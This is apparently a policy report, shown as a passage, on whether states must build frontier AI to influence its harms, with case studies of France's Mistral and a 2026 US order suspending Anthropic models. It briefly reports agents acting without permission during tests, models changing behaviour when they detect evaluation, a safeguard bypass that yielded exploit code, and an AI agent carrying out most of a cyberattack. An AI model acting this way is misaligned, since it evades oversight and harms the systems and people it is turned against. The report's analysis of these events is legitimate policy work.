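# Must a country build frontier AI to influence the harm it does?

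## The claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They power the leading chatbots, coding tools and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision). A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models, while people in nearly every country use them and bear the harm they do. Many politicians conclude that a country that builds no frontier model of its own will have little say over what such models do to its people. Other politicians and analysts, sometimes including people who have also argued the first view, think a government can get that influence by cheaper means. Large sums are at stake. In autumn 2026 the Canadian government took a $1.6-billion stake in Cohere, a Toronto AI developer, according to BetaKit's *Q&A* with the minister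 responsible.

### How a model comes to be, and where harm enters

A frontier developer, meaning a company or body that trains frontier models, first buys or rents many thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. Only a few firms in the world can make these chips or the machines that print them. The developer then trains the model on very large amounts of text, code and images, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts such material well. Further training shapes which requests the model answers and which it refuses. The developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities, alone or with outside evaluators, and decides on release. It can keep the model on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for abuse and cut customers off, or it can publish the parameters as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and nobody can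 recall. The last and longest stage is use, when other companies build products on the model and employers, schools, ministries and criminals use it.

Lawmakers can regulate either end of this sequence. Model-level rules apply to the developer and the model itself, while application-level rules apply to the products, deployers and users that rely on it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the difference matters because a model acquires its capabilities in training, every product built on it inherits them, and no single product reveals them all. For example, whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety tuning, but the images may appear anywhere the model is used.

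The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. For judging a country's influence, it is more useful to group harms by the stage at which they arise, because a government can do much more at some stages than at others.

Misuse happens when someone uses a model, but training gives the model the abilities they misuse, and release determines who gets access to them. Criminals already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks and can buy ready-made AI attack tools on underground markets, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the press release for Bengio's report. The developer and the criminal may both be outside the victim's country, in which case that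 country's rules on domestic use apply to neither.

Accidents in testing happen before a model is released. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of agents that acted without permission against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute counted nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. A law that applies only once a product enters the national market would have taken effect too late to prevent any of them.

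Loss of control means that people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut down a system. Its causes lie largely in training, and it could appear at any later stage. Testing may miss it because some models can now tell when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour accordingly. Bengio's team also raises this problem in the press release.

Job losses come almost entirely from how AI models are used. Training determines what a model can do, but employers decide whom to replace, and national labour, tax and welfare law shapes what happens to those people next. Cultural bias, which has no chapter of its own in Bengio's report, starts in the training data and reaches users through the model's answers. A government can respond by steering its own schools and offices towards a different model, an option it doesn't have against a foreign hacker.

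### How few states host a developer

A host state is one where a frontier developer is based, so the state's law and government reach the developer directly. Every other state is an outside state. Middle powers are outside states with enough market, industrial or diplomatic weight to affect how others use or supply AI. In *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht offers the G20 without the United States and China as shorthand for the group. Schwab and colleagues define it more broadly to include Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the more demanding rules for AI providers.

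The study by Schwab and colleagues covers nineteen states and the European Union. According to published estimates, as of 30 July 2026 no developer headquartered in any of them had trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold for frontier models in a 2025 California law. Schwab and colleagues chose the sample by this criterion, so it cannot prove that no third country qualifies. But it includes the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, and it is hard to name a likelier candidate that is missing. France and Canada come closest. Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto both train and release general-purpose models, but both fall below the threshold, so France and Canada count here as outside states, although BetaKit calls Cohere a frontier developer. Britain is harder to classify because Google DeepMind does much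 of its research in London but has an American parent company.

The frontier also moves. In its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* of January 2025, the UK government said that frontier models in 2024 used 10,000 times as much computing power as those in 2019, or roughly six times more each year, and that similar growth was likely until 2029. At that rate, if a country matched the frontier once and then stopped, the newest models two years later would use about forty times as much computing power as its own. Anyone who says that a country must build frontier AI is therefore asking it to keep spending on new models.

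### What the ministers said

Emmanuel Macron warned in 2023 that Europe might end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. By 2026, similar warnings were common among ministers.

Japan's digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, said on 5 June 2026 that the country risked becoming an "AI colony" if it did not press ahead with development. He was defending a bill that would let developers train models on people's medical and criminal records without their consent (AsiaOne, *Japan could end up an 'AI colony' if it falls behind*, 2026). His worry was about keeping pace, and if anything, the bill gives up some protection against harm for a better chance to build. Some opposition parties objected to it because of the risk of data breaches.

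Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, has made the case more often than most. In Montreal on 16 September 2026, he warned that if Canada did not build, it would have to buy capacity from someone else, if it did not innovate, it would have to rent, and if it did not set rules, it would have to follow another country's. *ALL IN 2026* (Fortin, 2026) gives the passage in French. Solomon listed rule-making alongside building but did not argue that one requires the other, and much of the speech was about data centres, electricity and computing capacity. He wanted sovereign AI, which is a good deal less than a frontier model. The term means models, computing capacity or data wholly or partly under a state's own control.

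On safety, he called for regulation instead. Six days later, after talks with G7 colleagues about a board that would evaluate models before release, he said that safe AI "will require global regulation in the sense of model testing and evaluation" (Narcity, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). He does make one argument for building AI as a way to reduce harm. In Global News' *Canada working 'alongside' partners on AI safety, minister says*, he describes the $150 million that Canada is putting into Bengio's attempt to build a safer kind of AI as leadership. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is working on systems that predict and explain without pursuing goals of their own, and Germany is helping to pay for it, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From All In 2026* (2026). The research may fail, and if it succeeds, it will reduce harm only to the extent that frontier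 developers adopt the method or customers prefer the result.

Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, also moved from building AI to international rules in a single speech. "Europe needs the ability to build AI power, not just buy it," he said in Tallinn on 5 November 2026, comparing reliance on foreign AI with Europe's costly reliance on Russian energy. On keeping AI under human control, ERR News' *Estonian PM* reports, he spoke of cross-border rules and the international call he had just signed for control of frontier models.

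The UK's 2025 *AI Opportunities Action Plan* contains the most direct official link between building AI and influencing the harm it does. In it, the government argued that whoever decides how AI behaves and how much care goes into its safety will have great power over people's lives, so Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". But the aim it states next is that AI should benefit the UK. The prime minister's foreword to the government's response to the plan is about prosperity, and contrasts countries that export breakthroughs with those left to import them.

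Pakistan's IT minister, Shaza Fatima Khawaja, spoke mainly about harm. In November 2026 she warned that foreign language models could reshape the religious and cultural outlook of young Pakistanis, and she likened the models' answers to the views of a young white man in California. The remedies she proposed, as Arab News reported them, were shared computing infrastructure, access to open-source AI and data-protection law, and did not include a Pakistani frontier model.

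Most of these speeches, then, are about income, growth and security of supply. Schwab and colleagues observe that for many governments, getting a fair share of AI's benefits is more pressing than preventing its harms. The Australian minister Andrew Charlton has said that the public connects the two, and that people feel the gains go offshore while the harm to their jobs and privacy happens at home. The two goals overlap in one way, which is that a government that can tax a large AI company has more money to help workers who lose their jobs to AI. But evidence that a national AI industry would pay for itself is not evidence that it would prevent other harms, such as cyberattacks.

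### Four arguments inside one claim

The speeches give several reasons for thinking that a country must build frontier AI to influence the harm it does. None of the speakers separates these reasons, and this report has divided them into four and labelled them.

The control argument is that harmful properties are settled in training and release, and that only a host state can direct those decisions. Leicht accepts much of this, writing that policy made where AI is developed has "outsized leverage over the entire world". For the argument to hold in full, later measures must be unable to make up for bad decisions in training, developers must be free to ignore the rules of every country but their own, and the host government must be willing to use its power. The national model must also replace foreign ones, because a country that trains its own frontier model gains no control over the American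 and Chinese models that its citizens may go on using, or that a fraudster abroad may use against them. Such replacement is plausible for a chatbot in Pakistani schools but implausible for a model used to attack a Pakistani bank.

According to the knowledge argument, only states that build the technology understand it well enough to govern it. But companies build frontier models, and a government learns what its companies know only if they tell it or the law compels them to. Schwab and colleagues summarise work by analysts at Chatham House, a London think tank, who list private ownership of the data on model capabilities among the obstacles to global coordination. The US government faces this obstacle too. So the argument holds only if hosting a company gives the state access to its files, and if testing, hiring and public research are poor substitutes for that access.

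The bargaining argument is that governments negotiating AI rules listen only to states that build frontier AI. Khawaja had something like this in mind when she cited United Nations research on how many developing countries had no part in the main governance initiatives. Countries are excluded, but whether they build frontier AI does not predict very well which ones. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe, the continent's human-rights organisation, helped to negotiate its 2024 convention on AI. Five were Latin American and none was African, Schwab and colleagues report. No Latin American state hosts a frontier developer, so those five were included for some other reason. But taking part in one negotiation is a modest kind of influence, and the argument may still hold in a narrower form, in which other states can speak but the states that host frontier developers decide what they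 will accept.

The final argument, from dependence, is that a state relying on foreign models cannot risk constraining their suppliers. This reasoning underlies Michal's comparison with Russian gas and oil, and Solomon's definition of digital sovereignty, in Castanet's *At AI conference, old-school telcos pitch cutting-edge digital 'sovereignty'*, as a digital economy "that someone else can't decide to turn off". A US order of June 2026 on access to Anthropic's models made the fear of being cut off more concrete. The argument's strength depends largely on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. If the gap is small, losing access does a state little harm; in July 2025 Leicht put the leading open models about half a year behind the frontier. Building a national model must also end the dependence, but it may only shift it to chip suppliers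 if the model is trained on imported chips.

The dependence argument is in tension with the control argument. If foreign developers could ignore an outside state's rules, neither they nor their government would have much reason to retaliate. Anyone who fears retaliation is therefore assuming that such rules can burden a developer.

### Necessary, helpful or sufficient

People who say that a country must build frontier AI to influence the harm it does could mean three things. They could mean that building is necessary, so a state without a frontier developer can do nothing about a given harm. They could mean that it is helpful, so a state has more influence with a frontier developer than without one. Or they could mean that it is sufficient, so a state with a frontier developer on its soil can be confident of influencing the harm.

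Suppose an outside state finds a dangerous fault in a model and gets the developer to repair it before release. This would show that building frontier AI is not necessary for influencing harms of that kind. Building might still help, since a host state might have obtained the repair sooner or obtained a better one. The example also doesn't test whether building is sufficient. Refuting that claim would require a case where a host state had the developer within reach and still failed to prevent the harm. Building may also be necessary for influencing some harms but not others. A state can act against sexual deepfakes through users and platforms at home, so its success there is little evidence about whether it could influence loss of control.

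Ministers tend to say that a country must build frontier AI to influence the harm it does. To justify a budget, they need the demanding claim that money spent on a national developer reduces harm more than the same money spent on something else.

There are four main candidates for that something else. A state can regulate from outside, by requiring foreign developers to meet its rules before they can enter its market. It can coordinate with other outside states, so that a developer or a host government cannot deal with them one at a time. It can use leverage from supply if it holds a chokepoint, a part of the supply chain that very few suppliers can provide and others cannot soon replace. Open Canada's *Canada Can Become Critical to the World* offers Canadians the example of the Netherlands, which has the chip-machine maker ASML. Or a state can concentrate on use and govern the products,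 deployers and users within its borders, which Leicht considers the tractable course in later work that Schwab and colleagues discuss.

Ten cases, the earliest from 1943 and the latest from the autumn of 2026, allow a test of the claim and of these alternatives. The same questions apply to each:

1. Which harm was at issue?
2. At which stage did it arise?
3. By what means did the state try to affect it?
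4. What changed as a result?
5. Would building have changed more?

The fifth is the hardest to answer because it concerns a developer that in most of the cases never existed. Answering it requires guessing what such a company would have cost, how good its models would have been, and whether anyone would have chosen them over the American or Chinese ones. The French case requires less guesswork than most because France has a national developer, though one below the frontier.

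## France and Mistral: a national developer below the frontier

In November 2023, when Mistral AI was seven months old, the French government tried to keep the EU AI Act from imposing binding duties on developers like Mistral. The European Parliament, the member governments and the European Commission were in final negotiations over the Act. Most of the text concerned applications of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, but the negotiators still disagreed about whether it should also bind the developers of foundation models, then the usual name for general-purpose AI models. The dispute was therefore about harms that arise when models are trained and released.

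### The dispute over foundation models

The negotiators had been making progress on a tiered scheme, with stricter duties for more powerful models, until France, Germany and Italy rejected it. The three governments changed course under pressure from their own AI companies, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's briefing *AI Act at risk* (2023). Their joint paper proposed an alternative they called mandatory self-regulation. Companies could choose whether to sign a code of conduct, which would then bind them, and no one would face sanctions at first (The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, citing a Reuters report). Developers would publish data sheets on their models, with the results of bias studies and the intended uses, and a European body would draw up guidelines (Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*). Some of that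 information would have helped a regulator, but as outlined, a developer could have met most of the code's requirements by publishing an accurate data sheet about a dangerous model.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued against regulating models themselves. "We cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage," he wrote, in a passage the programmer Simon Willison posted on his blog on 16 November (Willison (2023)). Mensch compared a language model to the programming language C, calling the model just a more abstract way of programming a computer. People can write malware in C, he said, but lawmakers ban the malware rather than regulate the language. The next day Emmanuel Macron told a start-up event in Paris that the Act should "regulate the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Firstpost's *France Prez Emmanuel Macron warns against over regulating artificial intelligence*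 (2023).

Mensch has a point about harms that depend on context, because a rule on use can distinguish between a hospital and a fraudster, and a rule on the model usually can't. But the comparison with C is weak. A C compiler contains no knowledge of how to break into a bank, so the programmer has to supply it, whereas a language model already has much of that skill. The developer decides in training how readily the model provides it.

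Mistral's conduct in 2026 is evidence against its 2023 position. When it opened a preview of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, in October, it monitored access and automatically blocked malicious requests. It also gave selected security companies and state authorities a private channel for testing the model's cyber abilities before general release (Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*). Mistral reports that the model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but concedes that the model could make real attacks easier, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Distributors of C compilers do not take such precautions. The French case for self-regulation was more or less that companies would take them without any law. Mistral might have done so, but binding duties had applied to it since August 2025, so there is no way to tell.

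### What France got

Negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on Friday 8 December 2023, and Macron attacked it in Toulouse the following Monday. Brussels Signal's *EU's AI regulation framework not a good idea, Macron says* (2023) quotes him as saying that "we are very far from the Chinese and the Americans" and that the EU could end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent". Računalniške novice's *Emmanuel Macron warns that the new act on artificial intelligence may hinder* gives a fuller version, in which he objects to rules that are faster and stricter than those of Europe's competitors. Most readers saw the remark in the *Financial Times*, where Margrethe Vestager, the Commission vice-president for digital policy, replied that the Act would strengthen innovation and give companies legal certainty (ANSA (2024)).

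Macron's remark only weakly supports the view that a country must build AI to govern it, though people who hold that view often cite it. He was warning that Europe would lose its industry if it adopted strict rules. He assumed that Europe could regulate things it doesn't produce, and thought doing so was a bad trade-off.

GZERO Media wrote in February 2025 that France had tried "unsuccessfully" to water down the Act for the benefit of companies like Mistral. That is mostly right, since the duties on general-purpose models are binding and the tiers survived. But after the three governments objected, the Commission offered a compromise that Taylor Wessing describes as weaker overall. The December deal also treated open-source and research models more lightly, which Marks & Clerk noted with some suspicion in *The AI Act takes one step closer*. The heaviest duties fell on models trained with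 more than a set amount of compute, a threshold that Bruegel expected the next generation of models to cross in *The European Union AI Act*. For a small French company that published its models' weights, this was a fair result. France probably deserves part of the credit, although open-source software had other supporters in Brussels.

France had influence over the AI Act because it has a vote on EU law and because France, Germany and Italy are the three biggest EU countries, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023). It would have had the same vote without Mistral. The company gave France a reason to use that vote, and France used it to lighten the burden on developers. There is no sign that having Mistral helped France obtain a safety measure it could not otherwise have had.

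### A state with a company to protect

The conflict-of-interest objection to national developers is that a state that has one will be less willing to constrain any of them. Mark Scott of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told GZERO Media that France pays lip service to AI rules, "but only in ways that, inevitably, support French companies". Jean-Noël Barrot, then digital minister, called the European Parliament's version of the AI Act "excessive" and said the objective was to see European systems develop, rather than have foreign ones set up in Europe (AI Business' *France*). The French state is also a customer of Mistral, whose clients include the armed forces ministry and the national employment agency. Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry in 2026 that about a fifth of the company's revenue came from public-sector contracts (Paperjam).

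A government can have this conflict without a developer of its own, though, because a country that hopes to attract a foreign laboratory has some of the same reasons to regulate it lightly. In February 2024, at the opening of Google's AI hub in Paris, France's finance minister complained in front of Google's chief executive that Europe habitually regulates before it innovates (Le Maire (2024), in *Discours de Bruno Le Maire à l'occasion de l'ouverture du Hub IA*). He described working with Google as a chance for France to succeed.

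France's defenders can reply that a state with no developer writes rules without knowing what compliance costs. Mensch told the inquiry that Mistral had five people working on compliance with EU rules on privacy, AI, data and copyright, which overlap but each require different paperwork. He thought Mistral, then worth €12 billion, could manage this but a start-up would struggle. In a policy paper, Mistral also asks the EU to define its systemic-risk thresholds and to delay new rules until the technical standards for meeting them exist.

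Legislators should know these things, and having someone nearby who can tell them helps. But five people out of about a thousand employees is half a percent of the staff, which doesn't sound like a burden that decides whether Europe has an AI industry, and the witness had an interest in making it sound heavy. Parliament also learned all this at a hearing, where it could equally question the European staff of an American company. The evidence gives the knowledge argument some support on the burden of rules. But Mistral can tell the French state only about the dangers of its own models, which are some way behind the frontier.

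### How far behind

Mistral published the weights of Large 4 on 29 October 2026, a day after the testing company Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of its Intelligence Index. This version combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports the leading models' scores at the launch. Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Large 4's score on the same version, recorded on 2 November.

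| Model | Developer's home | Score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 | closed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 | promised by 4 November |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | United States | 36 | closed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 32 | public |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 32 | public |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 | public |

Large 4 is a big improvement for Mistral, whose Medium 3.5 scores 5 on the same index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. It still trails the best open Chinese models and the American leaders. Large 4 costs about $2.06 per task in the index, while Opus 5.5 in its cheapest setting costs $0.98 and scores about 35, which is 23 points below its maximum. A buyer who cares only about quality and price would choose the American model.

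The size of the gap depends on the tests used. The best open model was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version of the index and 12 points behind on the new version, which has mostly private questions and gives more weight to long practical tasks. So it would be rash to convert these scores into a number of months. Raschka also points out that the tests are mostly in English, which matters for a model whose supporters value it partly for its French.

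Large 4 is probably below the frontier by the legal measure too. The survey by Schwab and colleagues stopped in July 2026, before Large 4 came out, but the model's training compute can be roughly compared with California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of text, that the model reads. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026), 52 billion of the model's 1.05 trillion parameters are active at any step. At about 3 × 10^11 operations per token, Mistral would have needed some 320 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, many times what developers of large open models have usually reported. The size of the training cluster also suggests that Large 4 fell short. *Souveränes ChatGPT?* (2026), published by t3n, puts the cluster at 3,800 Nvidia accelerators. If each sustained 10^15 operations a second, a plausible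 rate for a recent chip, the cluster would take ten months to reach 10^26 operations.

The same cluster would pass 10^25 operations in about a month. Above that level, the AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and the Act's exemption for open models no longer applies. According to news.at, Mistral's documents don't state how the company classifies Large 4. The model's licence might rule out the exemption anyway, since anyone who wants to offer the model as a service to others must buy a commercial licence. France may therefore have pushed in 2023 for an exemption that doesn't cover Mistral's best model.

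### What such a model can do about harm

The French government hoped a national model would bring more than growth. In an answer to the Assemblée nationale after ChatGPT appeared, it said it wanted tools shaped by the French language and culture, and did not want Europe to depend on powerful private interests. A model below the frontier could plausibly help with both cultural bias and dependence.

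Mistral says that Large 4 handles more than 160 languages. Researchers could test whether it answers French pupils with less of an American slant than Claude does, but an index of mostly English tasks doesn't measure this.

The case for a national developer is stronger on control of data. A ministry can run Large 4 on its own servers and send nothing abroad, and heise's *Mistral AI* describes the market for Medium 3.5 as customers who put European data sovereignty and self-hosting ahead of benchmark scores. But this benefit comes from having the weights and the hardware, and the ministry could run DeepSeek's better model the same way. The French model is therefore worth choosing only where officials distrust a Chinese model even on their own machines, as an army reasonably might.

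Large 4 is already useful as a fallback. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Journal du Net that some customers can't get full access to closed models and so can't use them to defend their networks. A weaker model that a hospital can use now is more useful to it than a stronger one it is still waiting to access. Mistral's Pierre Stock added that cutting off access becomes much harder once copies of the weights have spread across the internet. France would still need foreign chips to train a successor, but it could keep using Large 4.

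Stock's guarantee also binds France. If criminals find Large 4 useful, neither Mistral nor the French government can withdraw it, and the licence permits further training, which people use to remove a model's refusals. Before 29 October France could directly influence one model's release, as a developer's home state can under the control argument. Mistral then gave that control away to everyone, for reasons the government approves of. France has gained no influence over the models at the top of the table.

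Switzerland used public money to develop the language model Apertus, which heise's *Mistral 3* mentions as another European initiative beside Mistral. Researchers from ETH Zurich and other public institutions built it and released it in 2025 with the training code and documentation of the data. The European Open Source AI Index, by contrast, faults the Mistral 3 models for their lack of openness. A public model avoids much of the conflict of interest because it has no shareholders for the government to protect. It also adds a little to public knowledge, since outside scientists can study how training produced its faults. But Apertus gives Switzerland no more say than France has over how the leading developers train their models.

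If Mistral had reached the frontier, France would have had direct authority over one of the leading models, and its officials could have seen dangerous abilities as they emerged. But France would also have had a much larger company to protect. Both France and Mistral would struggle to afford a frontier model. Mensch told the inquiry that one gigawatt of AI computing capacity takes about $50 billion of investment over five years (Paperjam). In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion, by its own account the largest equity round of any European technology company. It hopes to have one gigawatt by 2029, but Mensch said that even this would not be enough. Some people want allied states to build a frontier model together because it requires so much money.

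## The United States in June 2026: what a host state can do

The United States has the direct authority over Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta that France lacks. It used that authority on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone that evening, and most users waited more than two weeks to get them back.

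### Who had access before the order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It held the model back from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, in a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to roughly 50 partners so they could find flaws in their own code before attackers did. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). On 2 June the company extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, citing the *Financial Times*, lists Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea among them. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements first, so some may not have started by the time of the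 order on 12 June.

Most of these partners ran power, water, health or communications systems, or maintained software that many others depend on. A French utility's access did not give the French government access. Only the American and British governments clearly had their own. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that both governments helped attack the safeguards of the next model, Fable 5, in the weeks before its launch.

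The EU was still negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, after a meeting in San Francisco on 29 May, but an ENISA official confirmed that the agency could not yet use the model (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and would have to regulate Mythos, very probably had no access either. In May a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access, if needed, once the office's enforcement powers began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*), but the offer that followed was for ENISA. Britain, an outside state with no law comparable to the EU's, was already testing Anthropic's models.

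### From the order to its withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreigners on its own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg's account, carried by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm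 Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check who was foreign, so it disabled both models for all users. Its other models stayed available, presumably including the Mythos Preview that partners abroad had just been offered.

A report by Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government has made little public case for the opposite view. Jeffrey Kessler, the official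 in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a new licence requirement on a single company. He cited a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and a rule about exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Neither provision fits this case well. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that a control on every foreigner, in every country and for any purpose, has no precedent under the military intelligence rule. The Commerce Department had also advised since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export.

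The legal dispute is over whether Anthropic "releases" its technology when someone abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer. The user never sees the model's parameters or code. The government could reply that a rival can collect huge numbers of answers and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the export rules for foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled programs, even though engineers can reverse-engineer those too. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later. The government may well have lacked the authority it claimed, but it got what it wanted because Anthropic obeyed at once.

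The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5, writing that "appropriate safeguards are in place" (Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations at first. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless coding requests. If weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic claimed, the classifier made the world only slightly safer. Anthropic's other concessions probably matter more. It promised the US government expanded early access to future models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

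OpenAI went through a quieter version of the same process. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was responding to a government request and objected to the restriction as a long-term arrangement, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company released the model to the public on 9 July, after more government testing and talks between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and two cabinet secretaries.

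### What access has to do with harm

A bank's safety depends partly on who first finds the flaws in its software. In July 2025 a Google AI agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Only attackers had known about the flaw until then, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. Attackers can use AI agents too. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

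University of Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) use both examples in their August paper, *Sovereign by necessity?*, to argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence. They write that if a country's enemies attack with such models while its own defenders are cut off from them, the country is in the position of an underfunded organisation running old systems.

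In July, British and American government testers measured how much a defender would lose by falling back on an open model. They compared Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish its weights, with the leading closed models. Given 41 recent flaws in a browser engine, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so about twenty times. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the intrusion in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller gap, but the closed models' advantage in this kind of work still looks large.

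That one success weakens the case for trying to stop attacks by restricting access. An attacker with an open-weight model can already break into a weakly defended network without an American account, and an order that denies allied defenders access to American models does not stop him.

The June cut-off probably did little lasting damage to security. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Anthropic says the slow part of security work is now checking and repairing flaws rather than finding them. The immediate harm was mainly to businesses that had to stop work partway through a task. A year-long cut-off during a conflict would be far more serious.

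Regulators also need access so that they can answer technical questions for themselves. The US government's testers could judge whether the Amazon bypass was dangerous by trying the old and new safeguards. Most other governments had to choose between Anthropic's account and Lutnick's. The order made no exception for the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable 5 only weeks earlier. Britain had learned about the model without building one of its own, but the US government could suspend its access in an evening.

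### How allies responded

Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the G7 at Évian that month, warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. In *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, called the suspension the arrival of the "kill switch" that Europeans had been talking about for months, and said that states and companies must make control of their digital dependencies a priority.

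The EU also kept negotiating, with some success. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that by September ENISA was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. ENISA got Astra about a week after its release, whereas Mythos had taken five months from Anthropic's first announcement. According to Techzine, which blames part of the delay on the American order, ENISA is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defence and does not have the later version, 5.1. The EU got this access without a frontier developer, but it came late, is only partial and can be revoked.

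A country with its own model as good as Mythos 5 could have kept its defenders supplied throughout June. This is the best evidence for the dependence argument in the whole episode. But Woodward and Rogoyski think training at the frontier is out of reach for nearly every state, because the cost of the leading models grows two to three and a half times a year and two countries control about 90% of the computing power. They recommend several cheaper measures together:

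- negotiated guarantees of access
- running models on hardware at home
- keeping open-weight models as a hedge
- pooling capability with neighbouring states
- developing and keeping skilled people
- continued spending on basic cyber security

The guarantees look weakest, partly on Woodward and Rogoyski's own evidence. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe paid for its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that such assurances are never fully credible. A guarantee might still be worth having if it provided a few months' notice, since Anthropic's customers got none in June.

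Domestic hardware helps only if a state has a model to run on it, and most states would have to use open-weight models, usually Chinese ones. If Beijing stopped its companies from publishing new models, the copies states already had would fall further behind the models attackers use each month. States could also pool resources, through anything from a shared data centre to the jointly built frontier model that Leicht has proposed. Basic security is probably the best value of these options, because it works against the attacks that succeed today, whoever controls the models.

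### Who decides

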